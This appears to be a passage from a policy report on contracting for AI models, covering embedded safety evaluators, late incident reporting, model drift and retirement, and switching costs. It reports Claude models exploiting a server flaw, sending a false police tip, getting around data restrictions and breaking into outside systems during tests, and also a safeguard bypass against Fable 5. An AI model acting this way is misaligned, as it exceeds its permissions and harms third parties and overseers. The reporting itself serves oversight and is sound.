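| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence; findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
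| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI may ask for redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some will be public |

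The OpenAI arrangements are short pilots. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, has six people there for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the research nonprofit Transluce, describes an unpaid six-week pilot from early December, with staff whom OpenAI approves. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give the unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not "employee-level", the access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

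Critics objected to that gap. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to give assessors deeper access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but said the programme fell short of the pledge, and both judgements seem right.

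METR's published work on Anthropic shows what a buyer might get from an outside review. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed part of the report in May and agreed with that conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Among other things, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative, a mistake that a buyer could not have found by reading the original report.

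METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

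That review was light and relied only on the internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions. Under the newer arrangement, METR saw far more evidence but could publish a smaller share of it. To avoid helping rival developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

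The embedded assessor, then, mostly gives the insurer an expert's opinion, which the insurer has to trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the insurer shouldn't, because METR's staff have social ties to the labs, there are too few of them, and Anthropic can withdraw their authority whenever it likes. An accountant with such ties would have to step aside. METR disclosed the ties itself, and its criticism of Anthropic's evidence doesn't read like the work of a captive auditor, but the point about authority is hard to answer. A large buyer could partly address it with a contract that requires the provider to keep an outside evaluator with stated access and to tell the buyer if it narrows or ends that access.

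*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model would undermine human control. By contrast, people can rely on an accountant's signature because other accountants know what the audit involved.

Another limit is that the assessors look for models that deceive their developers or sabotage research, so their reports will contain nothing on refunds. They can help more with facts about the provider's conduct, such as whether its monitoring covers every system it is supposed to cover. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case for inside access, arguing that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model.

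### Incidents that the provider finds late

Most notice clauses are written on the assumption that the provider can report problems promptly. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and notified each agency.

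In one case, Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, from January, until August, when it was gathering material to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. No customer could have done that search, and Anthropic might not have found the January incident without an outsider's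 request.

Outsiders sometimes notice problems with a model before its developer does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the British government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute publicly reported the incident in August, and Anthropic published its analysis in October.

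The insurer's draft term requires notice within 72 hours of the provider "learning about" a trick, so a provider that discovered a January trick in August would comply by reporting it within 72 hours of that discovery. The insurer could tighten the clause by requiring the provider to scan for agreed kinds of incident at fixed intervals, and by starting the 72 hours when an agreed scan should have found the problem. The provider should also have to search its older records for earlier cases whenever a new kind of incident turns up.

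The clause should cover incidents involving the model, wherever they happen. All of the incidents above occurred in testing or internal use, so a duty to report "incidents affecting the Customer" would not have covered them. The insurer would not have been told about them, even if its assistant ran on the same model.

The insurer also needs its own records, because a provider that deletes its abuse-monitoring logs after 30 days may have no logs from January left by August. If the insurer keeps its conversation and refund records for a year or more, it could search them for the same trick.

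### The cost of everyone checking

Providers can reasonably object that this is a lot of work for each buyer to repeat. At ten minutes an answer, grading 800 outputs by hand takes about 133 hours. If a thousand customers did that every quarter, they would spend more than half a million hours a year testing largely the same model. The insurer, which pays $2 million a year, can afford its share, but a firm spending $20,000 a year would pay more for the testing than for the model.

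Identity tests cost a few dollars and run without staff, so it hardly matters if every buyer runs its own. Graded tests of behaviour are expensive, but an independent tester could run one set for many customers and split the bill among them. The shared results would cover only the common model, so each buyer would still have to test its own prompt and tools.

Buyers could also form a consortium. Under the European Banking Authority's outsourcing guidelines, banks may already audit a common supplier jointly, and a group has more leverage than one customer when asking for access. The group could also pool evidence. Suppose ten insurers each run the sequential test against their own limits, on separate customers, and each gets a score of 1.5, far too low to accuse the provider of a breach. Because the scores come from independent data, the insurers can multiply them to get 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.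 If the provider were keeping all ten promises, a result that high would arise by chance less than one time in 20.

The insurers would have to agree in advance on when to combine their scores, since picking the best moment afterwards would bring back the false alarms. They would also have to tell one another what fools their assistants and how often, which companies competing for the same policyholders may prefer to keep private.

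## What happens to a safety promise when the provider changes the model?

A test result describes a model only on the day of the test. Suppose the insurer's refund assistant passes its test in September, and in October the provider puts a new safety classifier in front of the same model. Nobody knows whether the September result still holds, and the insurer sees nothing in the assistant's replies that would make it question the result.

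*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of provider changes that make test results out of date. Version drift is a change in how the provider serves the same model, such as a new filter, different infrastructure or new default settings. Product drift is a change in what the model's name refers to, because the provider retires the model, replaces it or sends requests for it to a successor.

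The insurer's draft term deals with version drift fairly well. Schedule A lists the model version and the classifiers, so a provider that swaps a classifier without agreement breaks the contract. But the draft doesn't cover what happens if the provider retires the model named in Schedule A. The provider could argue that the schedule lapsed with the model, and the insurer could argue that retiring the model was a breach. The 1% limit on invalid refunds probably carries over to a successor, since it applies to "the assistant", whichever model runs it. A promise based on the old model's system card probably doesn't, because the card describes only that model. The contract should therefore specify which promises carry over, and require the successor to pass the test before it answers any customers.

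### One audit, repeated after a year

Employers in New York City may rely on a bias audit of their hiring software for up to a year, which makes sense only if the software stays much the same. Facchini, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, tested that assumption with a simulated venture capital fund. Each model read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison the pitch stayed fixed, and the founders differed only in university and in name, which signalled gender and origin. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were not (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Combining 36 names with the six universities gave 216 founders, and each model judged every founder 25 times.

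Facchini ran this audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. By the second round, Google and Mistral had each retired one of the four models from the first. Together AI, the platform that had supplied DeepSeek's model, no longer offered it through the type of access the study used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a pinned version, was still available under its old name.

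GPT-4.1's behaviour changed over a year. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more on average than other founders, and a year later the gap was about €13,000. Its earlier preference for French names over White American ones had also disappeared. Across all nine measured effects, a shift this large would arise by chance about once in 200 times. No change in a single effect passed Facchini's strictest test, so the evidence for a change in the overall pattern is stronger than the evidence for a change in any particular bias. Five weeks later the elite gap had moved by only about €700, so ordinary fluctuation is a less likely explanation for the change over the year.

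The preference for elite universities persisted, appearing in all 16 runs of the original pitch and in 33 of 36 combinations when Facchini tried six models on six pitches. But its size varied a lot, and in DeepSeek's case its form changed too. The 2025 DeepSeek model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave the ones it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often and gave them about €9,000 more. Under a contract that limited only the gap in amounts, this would have counted as an improvement. The insurer could make the same mistake by limiting only the average size of unjustified refunds, if a new model approved smaller ones far more often.

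This is one researcher's study of one task. The 2025 responses did not record which model had answered, so Facchini cannot tell whether OpenAI changed how it served GPT-4.1 or swapped the model. Three of the four comparisons between a model and its successor also span a year, so the effect of the new model is mixed with any effects of time. Facchini repeated the test on each current model only once, which is too few times to measure normal variation. This matters most for Claude Fable 5.1, whose elite gap grew by about €34,000, from about €37,000, in five weeks, although the model's name did not change. Anthropic may have changed something, or the model may vary that much.

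### Other measurements of drift

Researchers first documented this kind of change in 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes in how they handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code, as Facchini recounts. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models. A later study tested early and late versions of GPT-3.5 for 18 biases in managers' decisions and found largely consistent answers, so drift does not affect every behaviour.

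For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a service offers a model) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints, or about one in seven. Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to share details when asked, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with published weights, so published weights give stability only to a buyer that runs the model on its own hardware. The method detects shifts in the probability of a single token, though, which do not necessarily make a model less safe.

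*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a change that did matter for safety. Between June and August, a model began refusing two veterinary questions it had previously answered under the same model name. One component of the bias under study halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single summary score could have hidden the change. This is another reason for the insurer to keep separate limits on wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

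### What the deprecation pages promise

Facchini also examined 43 passages from the public documents and terms of the five providers and Together AI, as they stood on 29 October 2026. The stated notice before a provider retires a finished model ranges from none to six months. No contract guarantees a stable model or notice of changes, and every contract lets the provider change or discontinue the service. Anthropic, for example, promises 60 days' notice in its documentation, which it can edit, but not in its commercial terms. Facchini sorted the passages with help from a language model, and no second person checked the sorting. Large customers may have negotiated better terms in private.

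Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice in two cases, and the provider fell short in both. Mistral promised six months' notice and gave three before retiring Mistral Large 2411, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.1, which will shut down on 14 January 2027. But these two cases make the providers look less reliable than they are. OpenAI's deprecation page shows a full six months' notice for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1, and three months' for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. OpenAI allows itself less time where "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", but it does not say on the page whether such concerns applied to GPT-4.1.

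OpenAI's customers may have an indirect claim, because OpenAI warrants that its services will conform to its documentation, and its notice policy is on its developer site. A company that had only three months' notice to stop using GPT-4.1 could argue that OpenAI had broken this warranty. It would have to show that OpenAI's policy promised six months when the notice was given and that no safety or compliance reason justified a shorter period, and prove what losing the other three months cost it.

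Anthropic has kept to its minimum notice period but now gives little more than that. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, users of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 had about six months' notice in 2025, whereas every retirement it announced in 2026 came with 60 to 62 days' notice. The page also gives current models an earliest retirement date, typically a year after release, which is more useful than the notice period to a buyer signing a one-year contract.

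The same model can have different retirement dates on different platforms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped working on Anthropic's own service on 30 November 2026. On Bedrock it will run until 8 April 2027, although the price may rise from January, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Of the models launched on Bedrock since September 2026, most get six months' notice and others get 45 days, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. GPT-6.1 Sol instead follows OpenAI's terms, including the exception for safety.

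| Service | Stated notice | Recent case | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for main models, less for safety or compliance | GPT-5: 6 months; GPT-4.1: 3 months | They fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days | They fail |
| Google's Gemini API | None for finished models | Gemini 3.7 Flash: announced and redirected the same day | They go to a successor, or fail |
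| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 6 months | They fail |
| Microsoft Foundry (May 2026) | 60 days; retirement date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead | Two GPT-4o versions: replaced by GPT-5.1 | Standard deployments switch automatically unless the buyer opts out |

The most worrying case for safety is when a provider redirects requests for one model to another. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a finished product on 13 August 2026. On 8 October it announced in its changelog that it had deprecated the model and was now sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The name Gemini 3.7 Flash contained a version number and looked pinned to one model. According to Facchini, Google did not disclose the change in the model's responses. For enterprise customers, Google Cloud announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out, but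 as of May it had not stated a minimum notice period.

For the insurer, a failed request is safer than one sent to an untested model. If the assistant stops working, customers wait for a claims handler, but if it silently switches models, it keeps issuing refunds with one that nobody has tested for that job, and its uptime record doesn't show the change. Microsoft lets standard customers refuse automatic upgrades, but their deployments then stop working when the model is retired. An insurer that chose this setting would need staff, or a second model that had already passed the test, to take over.

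### What each remedy leaves uncovered

Pinning a model version does not stop the provider from retiring the model or changing the systems around it. According to Facchini, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that infrastructure changes a few times a year can alter the output of an unchanged model. Microsoft goes further and promises that the weights of finished models will stay fixed and that security patches won't affect their outputs, but that promise is also in the documentation.

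Advance notice may not give the buyer enough time. Suppose the insurer's engineers need three weeks to adapt its prompt and refund tool to the successor, and the independent tester then needs ten days. Under a 60-day notice, that leaves 29 days, so if the successor fails, a second round of the same length would finish two days after the old model had gone. The successor may also reject the old settings. Anthropic's newer models, for instance, reject any temperature other than the default, so a contract that fixed the temperature at zero could not carry over.

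Notice also helps little if the successor isn't available yet. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, argues that buyers should negotiate a period in which both models run, and points to a clause in which the US government asks contractors for 30 days. Microsoft already aims for about 90 days on its most widely available type of deployment, but only about 30 for customers who reserve capacity. Overlap on one type of deployment may not help customers on another. When Microsoft moved customers from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 in March 2026, the regional deployments that switched had not previously offered GPT-5.1. Overlap also doesn't help with version drift, because the provider changes the system around the old model and offers no second copy to compare.

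Facchini recommends that every response identify the model version that produced it. With that information, buyers could have detected Google's redirect, but not whatever happened to Claude Fable 5.1, because its responses carried the same model name in both months. Adding a configuration number that changed whenever the provider altered a filter, router or default setting would make the record more useful. The number need not reveal what had changed, so it would give attackers little help, but the buyer would have to trust the provider to update it.

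Of the remedies, retesting after each change addresses safety most directly. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block an update until it meets the buyer's own safety and performance standards. A gate works when the buyer decides when to adopt a new model, but it can't stop the provider from changing the system behind an existing name. In that case the buyer needs an alarm to trigger the retest, and alarms have become cheap. The hourly probability checks in *Log Probability Tracking* cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint. For services that don't return probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes sending prompts on which two possible next words are almost tied, so that a small change to the model can switch the answer. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of prompts for every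 endpoint and applies a sequential test to the answers. With an alarm in place, the insurer would pay for a full refund test only when the alarm went off.

Facchini also suggests auditing a provider's whole line of models, since a property they all share will survive a replacement. This works for a persistent bias. A fund that found the preference for elite universities in every model could remove the university from the profile and not worry about which model came next. The audit helps the insurer less, because a trick that gets one model to pay may fail on its successor, and a new trick may work.

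### When a safety fix cannot wait

Providers have a good reason to refuse a rule requiring advance notice of every change. If someone discovers a phrase that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, or makes any refund assistant pay, a 30-day notice would leave every customer exposed for 30 days and might alert more attackers. If another company's customers found such a phrase, the insurer too would want the provider to block it that day, without waiting for the insurer's tester.

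When Anthropic brought Claude Fable 5 back on 1 July 2026, after nearly three weeks offline, the model had the same weights but a new safety filter. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model at short notice over security or compliance problems.

The case for changing a model without advance notice is strong when a new filter closes a known safety gap, and much weaker for routine retirements. Anthropic says that it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases", which is a commercial reason, so those retirements can wait for a notice period. A contract could let the provider change a filter immediately for a safety reason, but require it to tell the buyer within 72 hours that it did so and why. Without that requirement, the buyer cannot tell whether the change was urgent or merely convenient for the provider. Loosening a filter would normally need advance notice, except in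 cases such as a faulty classifier that has started blocking questions about medical emergencies.

Emergency fixes also complicate the remedy, because a hasty filter will usually refuse too much, which could push the insurer's assistant over its 3% limit on refusing valid requests. If the provider then had to refund a quarter's fees, it would be penalized for acting quickly. The insurer could suspend the refusal limit for 30 days after an emergency change and keep the 1% limit on invalid approvals in force. If the new filter refused 10% of the 9,500 valid requests in that month, claims handlers would have 950 extra cases, or about 160 hours of work. The extra work is reasonable if it closes a hole that fraudsters are already using, but only if the insurer has enough claims handlers to do it.

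## How hard is it to leave a provider?

The draft term lets the insurer end the contract without penalty if its refund assistant exceeds a limit and the provider does not fix the problem. Standard terms promise little about how the model behaves, so leaving is almost the only remedy a dissatisfied buyer has. Anthropic lets customers terminate at any time by giving notice, but leaving may still be very expensive.

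Before signing, the insurer can make providers compete for its business. It then spends money on prompts, tests and integrations that are worth less with any other supplier. Once it has, the provider can raise its price or worsen its service by nearly as much as switching would cost, and a sensible buyer will stay. Because of this hold-up problem, a promise without a good legal remedy protects the buyer only to the extent that it can credibly threaten to leave.

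Suppose moving the assistant would cost the insurer $600,000. Of this, $200,000 is for engineers and $100,000 is for tests, lawyers and compliance staff. The other $300,000 pays claims handlers to check every decision the new assistant makes for three months, which takes about 5,000 hours at $60 an hour. A rival provider offers equal quality at the same price of $2 million a year. Spread over three years, the move costs $200,000 a year, so it pays only if the current provider has made the insurer worse off by more than that each year.

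The provider could therefore raise its price by up to 10% before the insurer would save money by switching. Alternatively, it could leave the assistant's weaknesses unfixed until bad refunds cost the insurer an extra $200,000 a year, or 1,000 refunds of $200 each. The insurer receives about 500 invalid requests a month, so the share it refunds could rise from 1% to almost 18%.

A provider is unlikely to do this calculation for a single customer. It is more likely to neglect the insurer, because fixing a problem that affects only the insurer takes effort and the insurer will stay anyway. Published prices also give some protection, since a provider that raised them to exploit its settled customers would lose new ones. But this protection is incomplete. Bedrock may charge more for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from January, and only customers who have not yet moved off the model would pay the increase.

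Threatening to leave gives the insurer even less leverage over the legal terms. If the rival also sells its model "as is" and caps its liability at a year's fees, the insurer cannot get a better warranty by switching.

### What outsourcing clients did about hold-up

Clients and suppliers tried to limit hold-up through contract terms long before AI. Susarla, Subramanyam and Karhade (2010), in *Contractual Provisions to Mitigate Holdup*, studied IT outsourcing contracts. They looked at how detailed each contract was, how long it ran and whether the client could extend it, then checked which contracts the parties renewed. A summary by HKUST (2010), Karhade's university at the time, gives the sample as 103 American contracts from 1992 to 2005.

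Complex projects tended to have shorter contracts with an option to extend. Contracts with that option were more likely to be renewed, as were very detailed contracts. The three authors think this is because the prospect of more work encourages a supplier to invest in the client and discourages it from taking advantage of the client partway through.

Renewal is an ambiguous measure of success, though. A client may renew because it cannot afford to leave, as the Post Office did with Fujitsu. Parties that already expect a long relationship may also be more likely to write an extension option into the contract.

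The study also bases its argument on the supplier's investments. An outsourcing firm may hire staff and buy equipment for one client, which gives that client some power over it. A foundation model provider invests almost nothing specifically for the insurer, so the dependence runs one way, and the prospect of another $2 million a year will have little influence on a large provider. It might well influence a small vendor that sells a finished refund agent, and the insurer would give up little by offering that vendor an extension option tied to the safety test.

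### Why a buyer that cannot leave may stop checking

Lock-in can also weaken the buyer's own monitoring. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that decides how much to spend on reducing harm, and a deployer that then decides how closely to monitor. Evidence from monitoring helps the deployer recover part of its losses, and it exposes the vendor to penalties from a regulator. The deployer chooses the amount of monitoring, m, at which one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

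kₘm = κ(θ − e) · δ/(1 + s) · β · exp(−αt − βm)

The left side is the cost of a little more monitoring. On the right, θ − e is the chance of harm after the vendor makes effort e to reduce it, and κ is what that harm costs the deployer. With evidence, the deployer can recover a share δ/(1 + s) of the loss, and this share shrinks as the switching cost s grows. The remaining terms describe how much evidence the monitoring adds, given the vendor's existing openness to audit, t.

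When s rises, the deployer gains less from monitoring, so it monitors less. The vendor then faces less risk of a penalty and spends less on reducing harm. It still meets whatever documentation standard buyers insist on but goes no further, which Burnat and Davidson call proxy compliance. In their worked example, the chance of harm is 37% when s is 9 and 27% when s is 1. With s at 1, adding a strong independent audit brings the chance to zero.

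These numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes the link between lock-in and weak recourse, but it is still useful for comparing remedies. With no switching costs, the same equations still give about a 21% chance of harm, so easy exit alone is not enough. Strong enough audit rights work however locked in the buyer is. A buyer that knows it will find leaving hard should therefore use its bargaining power before it signs to secure access to evidence.

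### What moves to a new model and what stays behind

Some of what ties a deployer to a model is easy to move to another. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a paper on the market effects of cheap rival models, lists conversation history, tool integrations and technical configuration among the costs of switching, and calls them "not insurmountable". The insurer faces several other switching costs.

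| Tie | What the insurer can take with it | What it has to do again |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The text | Adjust and test it on the new model |
| Fine-tuned version | Its training examples | The training, because the tuned weights of a hosted model stay with the provider |
| Tool integrations | The refund tool itself | Adapters and permissions for the new service |
| Test suite | Questions and correct answers | Checks on whether the grader is reliable for the new model |
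| Staff habits | General experience | Learning which mistakes the new model tends to make |
| Committed spending | Usually nothing | Negotiating a new discount |
| Regulatory approvals | Records of how it obtained them | Any validation that named the old model |

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually detailed account of such a move at Verint, which sells customer-service software. Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly helping call-centre staff answer customers. Casey, Roberts and colleagues report that such forced replacements happen about once a year and affect every product built on the retired model.

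Eleven models passed Verint's checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. Verint then rejected OpenAI's two open-weight models because they could not reliably produce the XML format that the product needed. It rejected three others because the team could not be confident that they answered better than the old model, and another because it was too slow. No remaining model did everything, so Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most work, since it was available in every region, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite where the system had to process files.

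On Verint's own test set, Qwen3-32B was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the old model, at a lower price. The existing prompt worked well with the new model, and neither hand-written revisions nor automatic prompt optimisers clearly improved on it.

Two details matter for safety. The old model replied that it did not know on 11.7% of Verint's test questions, while Qwen3-32B did so on only 3.2%. This was an improvement for Verint, but an insurer whose assistant refers doubtful claims to staff would want to know if a new model referred far fewer. The best of Verint's five automatic graders accepted an estimated 37.5% of wrong answers on the same test set. The team graded 146 answers by hand to measure and correct for such errors. It can reuse that work in the next migration, so a good test suite is the only tie in the table that makes leaving easier.

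In other measurements, prompts transferred less easily. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes an application whose prompts grew from a few lines to a page when its developers moved it from GPT-4 to newer OpenAI models, which needed more explicit instructions. Verint's prompt already spelled out its rules and output format, which may explain why it transferred better. The insurer would do well to write out its refund rules in full from the start.

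Companies can also change models in the middle of a conversation. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested every pairing of nine models, with one handling a conversation and another taking over for the last turn. On a question-answering benchmark, the worst switch lowered the score by about 0.04, some switches raised it by as much, and switches among versions of GPT-5 made almost no difference. On a second benchmark, switching mainly affected how well the new model followed instructions from earlier turns. Failing to follow those instructions is the more worrying error for an assistant that has just told a customer what evidence it needs.

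Switching can also raise the bill. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and cached. For a conversation of 200,000 tokens, *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) found that the first message to a new provider cost about 26 times what the old provider would have charged with its cache. The increase came from losing the cache discount, since the new provider was 44% cheaper than the old one for uncached text. This hardly affects the insurer, whose customers write short messages, but it could matter to a firm whose agents work through long files.

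### The case that models are interchangeable

Switching providers may not be very hard. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that depending on AI infrastructure binds a firm less than depending on packaged software, because several providers offer similar models and the firm keeps its own code. Many companies already have accounts with more than one provider. In an a16z survey reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI models are the favorites for enterprise users right now*, 81% of enterprises were testing or running three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier.

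A company that uses several models can't necessarily replace one with another. According to figures cited in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), only 11% of enterprise teams changed providers in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. Over two years, Anthropic's share of enterprise spending rose from 12% to 40% and OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. This shift seems to have come mostly from new projects, not from existing ones changing providers. The low switching rate could also mean that most teams were content with their provider.

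Common standards make leaving a provider somewhat easier. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, lets the insurer describe its refund tool once and reuse most of that work with another provider. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that providers' own tool-calling formats still need adapters, and that memory features which store an agent's history with the provider make leaving harder. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) write in *Going Headless?* about software firms that connect to a large AI platform through open protocols: "The interface is portable; the economic position may not be."

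The insurer will have to migrate anyway when its model retires, which makes leaving less expensive. If $450,000 of its $600,000 switching cost would also go on moving to the provider's own next model, choosing a rival at that point costs only $150,000 more. With that cost spread over three years, switching saves money once the bad-refund rate passes about 5%, rather than 18%. The insurer's bargaining position is therefore strongest when its model is about to retire, and it should time its contract to end around then.

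Customers who can easily switch providers also protect those who can't. In July 2026 Anthropic decided to keep Claude Fable 5 in some of its subscription plans, having planned to sell it only by usage. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the change to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, subscribers who would never have left benefited too. This protection works for prices and features that everyone can compare, but it works badly for a weakness that only refund assistants have.

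### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a US export control directive barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

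The controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that weaker models could do what the researchers had made Fable 5 do, but it also trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft was to follow "as quickly as possible", with no date given. The new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests, and Anthropic began sending blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so the restored service differed slightly from the one a customer might have tested in Fable 5's first three days.

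The withdrawal did little damage, mainly because it came early. Forrester's *Total Recall* observes that most companies had not had time to build anything important on the models, and Gartner's *First Takes* also calls the immediate impact limited. Some software vendors switched their customers to other models. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* describes an automatic fallback to Opus 4.8, which the company reversed within seconds once access returned. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that switching models can itself require new validation, or violate customer commitments or sector rules (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

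A repeat could come at a worse time for customers. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the settlement between the company and the administration as a "fragile truce". If the insurer's assistant had been unavailable for those 19 days, about 6,300 requests would have gone to claims handlers. At ten minutes each, they would have taken over 1,000 hours of staff time, at a cost of roughly $63,000.

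The insurer could not have recovered that money under Anthropic's current terms. They allow Anthropic to suspend any or all of the service if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits providing it, and they exclude liability for any loss that a suspension causes. Anthropic promises only reasonable efforts to give notice. A separate clause excludes liability for the cost of buying a substitute.

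The legal ground is hard to object to, because no company can promise to defy an order. The other grounds are wider. Anthropic may suspend access if serving the customer "would result in a material increase in the cost", and on the most natural reading the increase need not come from a change in the law. It may also suspend the insurer because "any User" breaks the rules, so one policyholder's misuse could in theory stop refunds for everyone. A buyer with some leverage could ask for a narrower cost ground, a requirement that Anthropic act against the offending user before suspending the whole account, and relief from any spending commitment while the service is down.

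### Keeping a way out

The usual advice after June was to keep a second model ready. Forrester recommends software that can reroute work between providers, fallback models the buyer has already tested, and an inventory of every workflow tied to a single model. It also thinks that switching to a non-American provider would only exchange one government's controls for another's. Cosmic's fallback would have failed if Anthropic's whole service had become unavailable, because its main and fallback models both came from Anthropic.

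For the insurer, a real standby requires a second contract, a prompt adapted to the second model, and a refund test every quarter. If that costs $80,000 a year and cuts the cost of leaving from $600,000 to $100,000, the current provider's leeway falls from $200,000 a year to about $33,000. The standby could therefore be worth up to $167,000 a year. It justifies its cost by making the insurer's threat to leave believable, so the provider has to know about it. It would be poor value as protection against outages alone, since even one like June's every year would cost less than the standby.

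The insurer can also avoid depending on a provider by downloading a model's weights and running them on its own machines, since nobody can recall that copy. If it doesn't want to run the model itself, it can choose a published model that several companies host and change hosts without changing models. *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*, a blog post by the vendor Kilo, names three hosts for MiniMax M3 besides its Chinese developer. The prompts should carry over almost unchanged, but the insurer would have to test again because hosts can configure the same weights differently.

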